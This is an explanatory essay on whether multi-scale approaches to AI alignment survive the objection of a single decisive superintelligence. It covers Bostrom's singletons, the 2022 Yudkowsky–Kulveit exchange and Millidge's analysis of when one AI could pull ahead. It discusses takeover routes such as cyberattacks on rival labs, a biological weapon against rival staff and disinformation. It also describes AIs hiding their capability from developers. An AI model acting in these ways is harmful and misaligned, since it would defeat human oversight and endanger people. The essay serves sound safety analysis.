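# Do multi-scale approaches to AI alignment avoid the problem of a single decisive superintelligence?

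## The objection and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence do what people want, and to keep it from harming them once it becomes more capable than they are. Most researchers in the field study a single AI system, asking what it is trying to achieve and how they could change that. A smaller number think this focus is too narrow, because AI systems operate inside firms, and firms operate inside economies and states, which push events in directions that no single member chose. An AI system may also contain parts that work against one another. A multi-scale framing is an approach to alignment that considers several of these levels at once and how they relate.

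Critics object that multi-scale approaches assume many parties hold one another in check, and that one AI far more capable than all of them together would end this balance. Whether the critics are right depends on how AI capabilities grow, what "one AI" means, and what a given approach relies on to keep people safe.

### Groups as agents

In this literature, an agent is anything whose behaviour one can usefully explain by ascribing goals to it. For example, someone who knows that a supermarket chain aims to hold its market share can predict that it will respond to a rival's price cut, without knowing anybody who works there. The prediction still holds when the staff change. Calling the chain an agent does not imply that it has a mind or feelings.

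The staff also have goals, which need not add up to the firm's. A salesperson on commission may promise delivery dates that the warehouse cannot meet. In multi-scale framings, the firm is a superagent, a whole that one can usefully describe as having goals, and the people in it are its subagents, the parts that have goals of their own.

A human body is much more unified. Its cells share nearly all their genes and cannot live alone for long, so what is good for the body is nearly always good for the cell. Cancer is the exception, because one line of cells multiplies at the expense of the rest. Biologists use "superorganism" for a group of separate animals, such as an ant colony, that comes close to this unity. A firm is far less unified, which is why it needs contracts, wages and managers.

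Researchers apply different parts of these ideas to AI. Some want a general theory of how superagents and subagents shape each other. Others hope that people and AI systems will come to belong together somewhat as cells belong to a body. In the looser ecosystem view, there are many AI systems of differing power, and none can take over the whole. All of these researchers hold that nobody can judge an AI system's safety by examining that system alone, because much depends on its surroundings and on how its parts interact.

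Very few people work on multi-scale alignment. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates five to ten full-time equivalents. It describes the aim as modelling processes above and below the level of the individual AI, including agent-like ones such as cultures and intelligence-like ones such as markets. It names Richard Ngo, who has proposed a "scale-free" theory of agency; Jan Kulveit, who writes on hierarchical agency; Emmett Shear, with the company Softmax; and two organisations, Full Stack Alignment and the AI Objectives Institute. One paper it lists, *Collective cooperative intelligence*, has fourteen authors, more than the estimated number of full-time equivalents, so many contributors must do this alongside other work.

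### Singletons and decisive advantages

The critics' vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

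A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a civilisation whose advanced members have all come to accept fundamentally the same values, and a moral code, provided that its followers favour one another, enforce compliance and so spread it to everyone. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants could decide what it does.

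Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments on *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own defence would count as one. Another reader objected that humanity would then already live in a singleton. That goes too far, because Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to make world society as a whole act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, and no present code comes close. Still, how far a code meets that requirement is a matter of degree.

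Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he saw reasons to want a good one. It could end arms races, for example, or prevent a scramble for the resources of space. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. The alternative is a multipolar world, with several independent centres of power, none able to overrule the rest.

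A decisive strategic advantage could let one party turn a multipolar world into a singleton of its own making. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined it as superiority, in technology and other respects, sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, in which the holder has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Under both definitions, the advantage depends on the opponents as much as on the holder. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI could therefore be capable of killing millions of people without having a decisive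 strategic advantage.

The holder need not be an AI, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to a nation that races to superintelligence for military supremacy, and raises the question of whether cyberattacks, mass persuasion or economic weight could achieve the same result. If the holder is a single AI system, it is a decisive system.

History offers no clear example. One candidate, raised in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which Cortés and Pizarro each defeated millions with a few hundred men. Other readers answered that disease accounted for much of the Spaniards' success and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo later argued that an AI would find human factions to help it too. If he is right,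 the leader's strength should be compared with that of the coalition that actually forms against it, not with the combined strength of everyone else.

The other candidate was the United States in the first year of the atom bomb. One reader doubted this example because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace said that the United States was in any case a large fraction of the world, and that a small group could hardly have done the same.

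The American case also shows that a leader can have an advantage without using it. Bostrom argued that risk aversion and other considerations that might hold back a human organisation would restrain an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes this. It argues that power would help an AI pursue most goals, but that this doesn't mean the AI would seek power over the world, or that a superintelligence would get far enough ahead to take it. Those who do expect the advantage to matter think its first use would probably be against rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a leader who uses threats or military force to stop all other AI programmes.

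### Three senses of "single"

"A single superintelligence" may mean one mind, one set of goals, or one centre of power. Fiction often combines the three, but they need not occur together in reality.

A single mind, a single set of goals and a single centre of power are three different things. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each working on its own task without knowing what the others are thinking, are many minds, though they may all work towards the same end. A person torn between drinking and staying sober is one mind with two sets of goals. A democratic world republic would have billions of minds and no agreed set of goals, but it would be a single centre of power because nobody could overrule it. A single set of goals is the hardest of the three to define. Two would-be dictators might state their goal in the same words ("I should rule the world") and still be mortal enemies. Two agents share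 one set of goals, in the sense that matters here, only when success for one is also success for the other.

The objection to multi-scale framings needs only one centre of power. According to the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity would constitute a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. The same holds for a population of AIs. Pointing out that a superintelligence would consist of many cooperating parts therefore doesn't answer the critics if those parts would act together against everyone else. However, even if the critics prove that power will concentrate, they must still show that people will fare badly, since some possible singletons are good.

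### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky pressed a version of the objection in 2022 against a group of researchers in Prague. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. A multi-scale framing protects people through mutual checks among the members of a group.
2. Such checks hold only if no member, and no bloc acting as one, can beat the rest.
3. Far-superhuman AI will be able to beat the rest.
4. So the framing leaves the main danger untouched.

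Some proposals fit the first premise exactly. During questions at a Stanford talk in October 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed "a large ecology of intelligent agents and humans" under a common constitution. A reader transcribed his remarks in the comments on Grace's post. He conceded that humans would think too slowly to monitor the AIs, but said that AIs could monitor each other and that each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. Bostrom describes similar protections among states. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run neighbours give reformers a model. He notes that none of these protections would operate in a bad singleton.

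The second premise has an apparent counterexample. The army of a modern state could beat the rest of the population, yet courts and voters still restrain the government. The usual explanation is that an army consists of people, many of whom would refuse an order to seize power, so it would not act as one. This is why the premise specifies a bloc that acts as one. Critics worry more about AI than about armies because a set of AI copies with the same goals might include none that would refuse.

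The third premise goes back to a blog debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky observed that evolution had improved brains and brains had improved tools, but neither process had done much to redesign itself. An AI that could rewrite its own design would use each gain to make further gains. Yudkowsky expected this recursive self-improvement to lift one project far above the rest of the world. Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from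 a large community of builders and users. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting some sixty doublings of capability within about a week. Yudkowsky thought that too fast, and his *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) maintains that a two-year rise would support his argument just as well. Hanson replied that the world might then notice after one year and have another in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky expected the world to respond too late, and answered that projects had kept secrets for two years before.

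The premises establish that mutual checks would fail once such an AI exists. This falls slightly short of the conclusion that the framing leaves the main danger untouched. To reach it, one must also assume that the framing offers only mutual checks, and that nothing it says about the period before that AI exists would make much difference.

A defender of multi-scale framings can reply in three ways. One is to argue that no far-superhuman AI will be able to beat the rest, because takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far-superhuman AI, will be slow or will happen in many places at once. Hanson gave a reason to expect the latter in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised. He suggested that intelligence is fragmented, much as an economy is divided into industries, so a key insight in one area would not bring an immediate advantage in the others. The strength of this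 reply depends heavily on how large a lead is decisive, which depends on how quickly the leader improves and how soon its rivals follow.

A defender can also deny that the framing relies on mutual checks. A theory of how parts combine into a whole with its own goals might apply as readily within a single decisive system as to a society of rivals, and it would not need a balance of power to be true or useful. Or a defender can accept the argument about checks and hold that collective dynamics still determine what gets built. Before any AI can overrule everyone else, firms, investors, governments and the AI systems already in use will have settled who builds it, how quickly, and for what purpose.

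## The 2022 exchange between Yudkowsky and Kulveit

In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, newly formed at Charles University in Prague, introduced itself on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the risks of AI. The group, whose two core members were Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, took a multi-scale approach to alignment. In the comments, Yudkowsky called this approach "a simply bad paradigm", and Kulveit replied at length.

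### Interfaces and three strands of research

The group's central idea was the alignment interface, its term for the boundary between two systems with different goals. There is one between an AI and its developers, and another between an AI company and a government. Researchers usually study one interface and leave out the rest of the world. They might work on aligning the first powerful AI with its creators, for example, and trust that AI to sort out politics afterwards. This is reasonable if the problems at different interfaces barely affect each other, but Kulveit and his colleagues thought there was a good chance that they interact strongly. For example, a narrow AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people would probably affect domestic and international politics, which in turn determines what developers may build.

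The group described three strands of work, beginning with hierarchical agency. Game theory describes how agents at the same level deal with one another, such as two firms in a price war. Kulveit and his colleagues knew of no equally good mathematics for how a superagent deals with its own subagents, and they wanted to develop a "vertical game theory" that would cover influence in both directions. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, covers only members' influence on the group, but groups also change their members. A cult gets better at pursuing its goals by making its followers less able to pursue their own. A team may compete with its company for the loyalty of people who belong to both. One commenter observed that economists who study organisations already have a great deal of game theory about firms and their employees, though they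 haven't solved their problems either.

Another strand concerned principals in conflict with themselves, a principal being the person or body that an AI serves. In the group's toy model, a person *H* consists of several parts *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The parts share one picture of the world but want different things, and a procedure Σ, such as a vote, combines their preferences. An alignment method is a function *f* that takes *H* and yields an AI, *A* = *f*(*H*). "Aligned with *H*" has several meanings, which lead to different outcomes. Suppose three parts of someone want a quiet evening and two want to go out. An aligned AI could side with the majority every night, give each part its share of nights, or work out what the person would want after thinking it over. The group also saw a danger in successful alignment, because an AI that serves someone well may have a reason to make that person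 more consistent, and nobody knows what such pressure would do to people.

The remaining strand, ecosystems of AI services, drew on Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", which describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised systems. The group asked what forms competition would push these systems towards, and whether patterns might emerge that nobody designed but that behave as if they had goals of their own.

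Only the ecosystem strand assumes a balance of power outright. The group defined its scenario as one in which "no single agent has sufficient power to take over the ecosystem". This is a definition, not a prediction, so whatever the group learned about protecting people in such an ecosystem would apply only while no agent had that much power.

Hierarchical agency doesn't need this assumption, since the group meant it to apply within a single mind as well as to societies. One commenter pointed out that a three-layer neural network can equally well count as one agent or as three agents that pass messages, and that it learns the same way in either case. A decisive system could therefore have subagents too. However, part of the group's case for the topic did rely on a balance of power. In a footnote, the group argued that superagents hold much of the world's power today, and that this would probably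 continue in a continuous takeoff even as machines gradually replaced the people inside them.

The work on conflicted principals depends least on a balance, because the problem it addresses becomes more serious without one. If an AI presses one person to be more consistent, that person's friends can push back, but nobody is in a position to resist a decisive system that does this to everyone.

### Yudkowsky's objection

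Yudkowsky started from the interface between developers and one AI. He wrote that the problem there is far harder and far more lethal than at any other interface, and different in kind.

Yudkowsky then argued that skills from the other interfaces do not transfer to the technical problem. An AI company has to worry about an employee selling its code to China, because that could end the world. But learning to prevent this teaches nothing about how to build an AI that won't destroy the world by itself. He also thought that governments had no idea what was going on, and that proposals to win over the major ones were "wholly disconnected from reality". Even if someone succeeded, he argued, the skills required would have almost nothing to do with the technical problem.

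Finally, Yudkowsky argued that nobody had a plan for the technical problem, so those who understood it stayed fairly quiet, while others moved to problems that looked easier. These people then drew a neat diagram in which the easier problems appeared to be connected with the hard one. He saw nothing more than this in the Prague group's announcement.

In a further comment, Yudkowsky allowed that some governance work could let humanity "die with more dignity", provided that the people doing it understood how bad the situation was. The phrase alludes to his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which announced "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His stated reason, as Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), was that humanity was not going to solve the alignment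 problem.

These comments don't mention a balance of power, but Yudkowsky must have assumed that none would hold, because a failure at one interface can kill everybody only if the AI can overcome any resistance from people, states and other AIs.

The claim about skills is weaker than the claim about difficulty. Yudkowsky's two examples, theft and lobbying, come from security and governance, and they don't show that a theory of superagents and subagents would be useless for understanding an AI, which may have conflicting parts. But Kulveit had conceded something to Yudkowsky's side in an earlier discussion, found on his LessWrong comment page, *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that the core alignment problems "are the same and manifest at all levels", but that the solutions differ, because one can often put a human at some strategic point in a weak system, and this stops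 working as systems grow stronger. He was comparing AI systems below human ability with systems above it, so his remarks extend to firms and states only by analogy. If similar problems can need different solutions, experience with firms or weak AIs may help researchers recognise what is wrong with a superhuman AI without helping them fix it.

The argument about motives could explain why a researcher chose a topic, but the easier problem that people drift towards can also matter.

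### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit tried to identify the intuition behind these steps rather than answer each one. He proposed that Yudkowsky thought in sharp categories where Kulveit saw gradual change. As Kulveit understood him, Yudkowsky divided AI systems into those too weak either to kill anyone or to help with alignment, and those strong enough to help, which kill everyone by default. Kulveit expected capabilities to grow mostly continuously. He accepted that sudden large jumps sometimes occur but thought people could often see them coming. Developers with reasonably good oversight and some ability to read their models' internals could then slow down in time.

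Kulveit concluded from this that if AI improves gradually, it will have changed governments, international relations and daily life well before any system could take over. He thought Yudkowsky imagined politics staying much as it is today until a model in some data centre learned to reason in the dangerous way and everyone died soon after. Kulveit considered this possible but thought a much stranger world was more likely. He was also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about existing governments. He wrote elsewhere that during the covid pandemic it had been easier than he expected to get them to listen and act "marginally more" sensibly. That is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that governments cannot be influenced, though a government gives up much less by improving its pandemic policy than by stopping a profitable AI race.

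Kulveit next addressed what he took to be Yudkowsky's best hope, in which the leading team builds an aligned AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, forms a singleton and prevents anyone else from building another. He called this an implausible and dangerous way to solve politics. He argued that with continuity, there will usually be no decisive advantage to gain, because the most powerful AI will still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which will fight back against any takeover attempt.

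At the end of his reply, Kulveit granted that with a more "discrete" view he would be much more pessimistic about both his own research and humanity's prospects. He therefore agreed with Yudkowsky about what would follow if capabilities jumped, so the case for the ecosystem strand depends heavily on whether they will.

### Could an ecosystem prevent a decisive system?

Kulveit also wrote in his reply that people would need to solve "ecosystem alignment", which might include coordination "to prevent formation of superintelligent and unbounded agents". This idea was missing from the announcement, where the absence of an agent that could take over was part of the definition of an ecosystem. In the reply, that absence became something the ecosystem's members would have to achieve. On this view, Yudkowsky's decisive system is no longer a counterexample to the framing, because preventing such a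 system is part of ecosystem alignment.

The task is hard because members of the ecosystem would have to notice that some system was on its way to overpowering them, agree that it was, and act while they were still stronger together. Each would be tempted to leave the work to others, since acting would be a burden and even those who did nothing would benefit. Some might expect to do better by siding with the rising system. If that system understood its position, it would have good reason to appear weaker than it was.

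Kulveit thought good mathematics might help, much as the mathematics of mutually assured destruction had helped to prevent nuclear war. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Nuclear deterrence works between powers that can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. It gives them a reason not to use their weapons, but it did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building thousands more. An ecosystem would have to restrain a system's growth, possibly before that system had harmed anyone. Deterrence would also end if the system could disable its rivals' means of retaliation.

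Attempts at prevention could also start a war. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, which also argues for many centres of power, likewise treats takeover by a single AI as something that must never become plausible. It mentions "first strike instabilities", in which each side has a reason to attack first. A state that expects its rival to complete a decisive system next year may decide it has to attack now.

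If the members succeeded anyway, their coalition would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it could reliably find and stop every dangerous project, including those of its own members. The world might remain multipolar in trade, culture and most of its laws, but nobody could overrule the coalition on AI. Kulveit could consistently accept this singleton because it would come about by agreement, and he objected to one that a single team's AI creates by getting far ahead. It would still be a different world from the one in the announcement, where many systems of varying power happen to keep each other in check.

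Kulveit's reply answers the charge that the ecosystem strand overlooks the decisive system, but the exchange contains no method for reaching his goal of a future in which no single AI can kill everyone. In a discussion under his follow-up post, *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), a reader agreed that everyone should want such a future but thought it might not be realistic. Whether the ecosystem strand can do anything about a decisive system depends on how much time there is to organise, and therefore on what "continuity" means.

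### What "continuity" covers

One commenter on the announcement objected that Kulveit had bundled together three assumptions that need not stand or fall together:

- Models that behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models, so a small change to a safe model will not produce a dangerous one.
- Takeoff will be slow.
- Developers can build models that are too weak to threaten humanity's survival but able to help enough with alignment.

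The commenter was right that a slow takeoff doesn't rule out abrupt changes in alignment. Even if takeoff lasted ten years, a small change in training might still turn a helpful model into a hostile one. The commenter also agreed with Kulveit that the world may look very different by the time the most powerful systems arrive, and partly for that reason thought Yudkowsky was too confident of doom.

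In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit accepted that continuity in one respect does not imply continuity in another, but said the assumptions seem strongly correlated in practice. He also suspected that people's intuitions about continuity come more from how they do mathematics than from observing the world. If so, the correlation may exist only among researchers' opinions, in which case it gives no reason to think the assumptions are true together.

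The post does clarify how continuity would help. A very steep curve can look like a step function from a distance, but it passes through all the values that a step function skips. In AI, those values are systems of intermediate ability, which would give developers more than one attempt at alignment. Kulveit imagined developers who keep testing a model for deception as they train it. If its abilities grow continuously, they will meet a model that tries to deceive them but is bad at it before they meet one that is good at it. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successor.

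Readers asked how fast progress could be before continuity stopped helping. One described an AI that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is continuous in Kulveit's sense, and saw no practical difference from a jump. This reader expected people to waste even two years, and thought that only something like thirty would change the situation. Kulveit answered that developers would still be choosing to continue the training once the AI had passed roughly human level, and that with sensible oversight they would notice and stop, perhaps because a smaller disaster had already made them careful. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level while it kept getting stronger, so developers would not recognise how capable the intermediate systems were. Continuity therefore helps only if oversight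 can keep up with the AI's progress and is hard to deceive.

The three assumptions together don't establish Kulveit's claim about the balance of power unless rivals also stay close behind the leader, which smooth progress doesn't guarantee. If two projects follow the same curve six months apart and capability doubles every ten years, they are nearly level. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 64 times as capable as its rival.

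In a 2018 passage that a reader quoted to Kulveit, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued that the main question is whether early progress will come from existing systems that keep improving or from new systems that improve much faster from the start. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose developers had taken apart and rebuilt the design of its predecessor, AlphaGo, rather than just training it more. AlphaZero learned faster as a result. Kulveit replied that he did not expect the difference between better training and better designs to be necessarily large. If Soares is right, the second-best project may still be improving an older design after the leader has switched to one that improves faster.

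### What counts as success

Another commenter defended the framing without relying on continuity or a balance. This commenter saw the interfaces mainly as a way to think about what it means to align something that may be in conflict with itself, rather than as a point about governance. The commenter argued that researchers who consider only the developers and one AI don't really know what their goal is, beyond something like "not losing right away", and that people might survive but end up in a future they would now find repugnant, after endorsing every step toward it.

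Yudkowsky had set a much lower standard. In a passage that *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quotes, he asked only for good reason to believe that a useful AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) "will not kill literally everyone". The two standards are compatible, because someone can accept that survival comes first and still want to know what humanity should ask for if it survives, especially if a decisive system might settle the answer permanently.

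Kulveit's work has moved towards the broader question. He warned in *Continuity Assumptions* that continuity "does not solve alignment" and may make some problems harder. Even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless, with no idea of what was happening in the world. In a podcast interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) introduced him as working on a mathematical understanding of systems made up of humans and AIs. That November, Kulveit published *Hierarchical Agency*, a post arguing that alignment research needed a formal theory of the subject and still lacked one. In January 2025 he posted *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns how humans could lose control without a decisive system. He has since described the group's work as covering this topic, broader strategy, and the psychology of large language models.

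### Whether continuity is the crux

Kulveit had offered continuity as the likely crux between himself and Yudkowsky, a crux being a belief that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. One commenter, whose reaction to the announcement had been much like Yudkowsky's, denied this and guessed that Yudkowsky would too. Kulveit responded by asking whether, assuming continuity, AI systems would do much of the alignment research inside companies such as OpenAI, whether the rest of society would try to influence that research, and whether AI would take over part of the work of coordinating states and firms. He also asked whether it matters if 300 or 30,000 people work on the technical problem. These questions explain why continuity matters to Kulveit, but they do not show that accepting it would change Yudkowsky's mind.

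Later evidence supports the commenter. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone if built with present methods. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have written a new book*, a critical review from the same year, noted that the two expect recursive self-improvement but do not need it for their argument. In the book's disaster story, humanity loses even though an AI called Sable decides that it can't yet rapidly improve itself, because it has not solved its own alignment problem.

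The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that a gradual rise to superintelligence would be valuable because people could align each generation of AI with help from the one before. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with help from several MIRI staff, argues that a gradual takeoff is better than a sudden one only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. It compares the situation to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers, and the tests he passed when he was weak are weak evidence of what he will do now. MacAskill responded by asking how anyone could be so sure that the extra time and the help of intermediate systems would not be enough.

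The story of the general is a good illustration of why gradual growth doesn't make one AI trustworthy, but it is less relevant to a balance of power because it has only one general. If every general gets one soldier a day, none becomes stronger relative to the others. Kulveit's claim was about relative strength, so a critic has to show that one general will recruit faster or that several will conspire. The reply to MacAskill objects to relying on rival AIs for a different reason. It says that people keep imagining good AIs that will restrain the bad ones, and that such protection "always" exists in stories about the future and never in anything observable today.

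Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect rival AIs to provide safety, so they call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. This is a change from 2022, when Yudkowsky thought it unrealistic to try to bring the major governments on board. He could still say that political skill won't align an AI, but he now wants people to act at the interface between governments and AI companies, which he had treated as a distraction from the technical problem. A halt would require many independent parties to cooperate so that none builds a system that could overpower the rest. Kulveit's ecosystem required the same cooperation, but he expected AI systems to take part in it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act before such systems are powerful enough to matter.

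## Millidge's conditions for one AI to pull ahead

Even with continuous progress, rivals must stay close enough to the leader to preserve the balance of power that Kulveit expected. In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay about when one AI could pull too far ahead. Millidge imagines an AI whose goal is to dominate all others and asks what would make domination easier or harder. He concludes that the conditions for success are restrictive and probably won't hold, but calls confident predictions on the subject foolhardy.

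### The lead and the doubling time

Millidge's first condition is the leading AI's lead over its rivals. The further behind they are, the longer it has to act before it faces an equal. Millidge also requires the time the leader takes to double its capability (its doubling time) to be much shorter than its lead.

Some arithmetic that is not in the essay illustrates the condition. If the leader and a follower both double their capability every *d* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower.

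| Doubling time | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 | 2 |
| Two months | 2.8 | 8 |
| One month | 8 | 64 |
| One week | about 8,000 | about 67 million |

There is no exact unit of capability, so "64 times as capable" is imprecise and the table gives only a rough idea of how much speed matters.

In his early work, Yudkowsky assumed doubling times of seconds to hours, since an AI might think as fast as a computer processor, which performs billions of steps a second. Millidge points out that today's systems produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Training a successor takes three to six months, so an AI with a six-month lead could train only one or two generations of successors in that time. Obtaining more chips and electricity also takes months or years.

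These limits might not last. An AI could learn new skills as it works, as people do, without anyone training a new model. Engineers can also change the software around a model much faster than they can change the model itself. Millidge admits that the essay is mostly about an AI automating an AI company, which is slower than an AI improving itself directly.

### Returns to self-improvement

The doubling time may also change as the AI improves. A more capable AI is a better researcher, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement may take more work. A simple equation can represent the balance between these effects:

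dx/dt = k·x^p

Here *x* is capability, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* describes how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. This is again an illustration. If a follower goes through the same growth as the leader after a fixed delay, there are three cases:

- If *p* is below 1, the follower catches up in relative terms. With *p* = ½, capability grows with the square of time. A leader 12 months into the process is four times as capable as a follower 6 months into it. Four and a half years later it is only 1.2 times as capable.
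- If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant, as in the table.
- If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the ratio keeps growing. Take *p* = 2 and a curve that would reach infinity after 24 months. A leader with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its follower in month 18 and seven times as capable in month 23. Since nothing real becomes infinite, some limit must slow the leader down, and the follower may then catch up.

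Millidge's main text says that in the middle case, exponential growth, the leader can pull far away from its competitors. This is in tension with a footnote, which implies that competitors would stay a constant proportion behind, and would catch up if growth were slower than exponential. Both can be true if the main text is about the difference in capability and the footnote is about the ratio. If the leader's capability rises from 2 to 2,000 while the follower's rises from 1 to 1,000, the difference grows a thousandfold but the ratio is still 2. The difference might matter against a fixed obstacle, such as a security system that nobody updates. The ratio usually matters more against rivals who are also improving, so the footnote is the better guide to whether one AI could dominate the others.

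Later, Millidge suggests that a head start of a few months could compound until the leader overwhelms everyone. If growth is exponential, the leader must also grow at a faster rate for this to happen. If the leader doubles every five months and its follower every six, the ratio between them quadruples in five years. A leader might manage this by earning more money, buying more chips, or keeping its best AI researcher for its own use.

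Millidge thinks returns are probably below the exponential case. Developers have to keep doubling the resources they put into training to get the same reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms seem to have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, even though the field that improves them was growing rapidly. As counterevidence, Millidge cites Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, which apparently didn't need exponentially growing investment. All of this comes from a time when people did nearly all the research, so it's weak evidence about what happens when the researchers are AIs that get better with every generation.

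### From capability to power

A much more capable AI would still have to turn its capability into power before its rivals caught up. Among people, intelligence goes only loosely with political or military power. Millidge expects AI to apply its intelligence more evenly across different tasks, and considers several ways in which it might attack:

- **Cyberattack** seems the fastest. The leader could break into rival laboratories and delete their models, or plant small errors that nobody would trace.
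- **A biological weapon** against rivals' staff might take weeks or months to prepare. The attacker would have to work in secret, while the defenders could openly use AIs nearly as good as the attacker's.
- **Political influence** is probably too slow, because elections are years apart.
- **Buying up rivals' staff or all the available chips** would probably also take longer than a lead of a few months.
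- **Disinformation**, such as convincing but false research papers, might work in time, but Millidge has little evidence about it.

The offence-defence balance therefore matters most in computer security. Millidge thinks it generally favours the defender, but also suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Millidge doesn't say in the essay whether that skill would outweigh the defender's advantage.

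An attack could also help the leader without defeating its rivals outright. Suppose capability doubles every two months and sabotage sets every rival back six months. A six-month lead then grows to twelve months, and in the simple model, the leader goes from 8 times to 64 times as capable as each rival. Even a laboratory that can recover from any attack may therefore lose if recovery takes too long.

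Millidge argues that better security against such attacks protects people from a misaligned AI but also stops an aligned AI from disabling misaligned competitors. It makes a multipolar world more likely, which Millidge thinks could be more dangerous than a world with a single leader. Similarly, someone who expects a singleton to be bad has a reason to help the second-placed project catch up, even though a closer race leaves everyone less time for safety.

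### Coalitions against the leader

Even if no AI can seize power quickly, one might still outgrow the others. Millidge compares this to strategy games like *Civilization*, in which a larger empire has more cities and so produces more science and soldiers, which help it win more land. A human player who gets ahead of the computer-controlled empires usually keeps getting further ahead. But when all the players are human, the others see the danger and ally against the leader. Millidge reports that such games usually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength.

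In the simple model, suppose that ten equally capable followers pool everything they have. The leader is stronger than all of them together only if 2^(L/d) is greater than 10, so L/d must exceed about 3.3. With a six-month lead, its capability would have to double in less than about eight weeks. A hundred followers would raise the threshold only to about 6.6. The coalition has to double its membership to offset each doubling by the leader, so it would soon run out of followers to add.

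The capabilities of a coalition's members also don't simply add up. Their chips, factories and soldiers roughly do, and a coalition would probably begin with most of the world's supply. But ten average chess players who confer don't play like a grandmaster, and ten AIs with similar training may all overlook the same weakness. An attacker may also be able to enter the coalition's systems through its worst-defended member. Members with different strengths, however, can be worth more together than separately. The true threshold could therefore be well above or below 3.3.

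Games also make coalitions look easier than they are. Millidge notes that players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical states communicated slowly and had other goals too. Millidge thinks rival coalitions replaced internal disorder as the main obstacle to a single empire only around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Like Kulveit's ecosystem, a coalition would also struggle to recognise the danger and act in time. If its members are AIs, they may restrain the leader and still leave humans out of the settlement.

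### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Millidge's limits on speed come from the way companies build AI now. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a different kind of AI won't have these limits. Byrnes doubts that large language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects someone to discover a much more efficient, brain-like method in "probably 5–25 years".

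Byrnes's argument starts from the human brain, which already uses such a method. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has found yet. An AI built on it could learn a new job by itself, as a person does, so nobody would have to adapt it to each industry.

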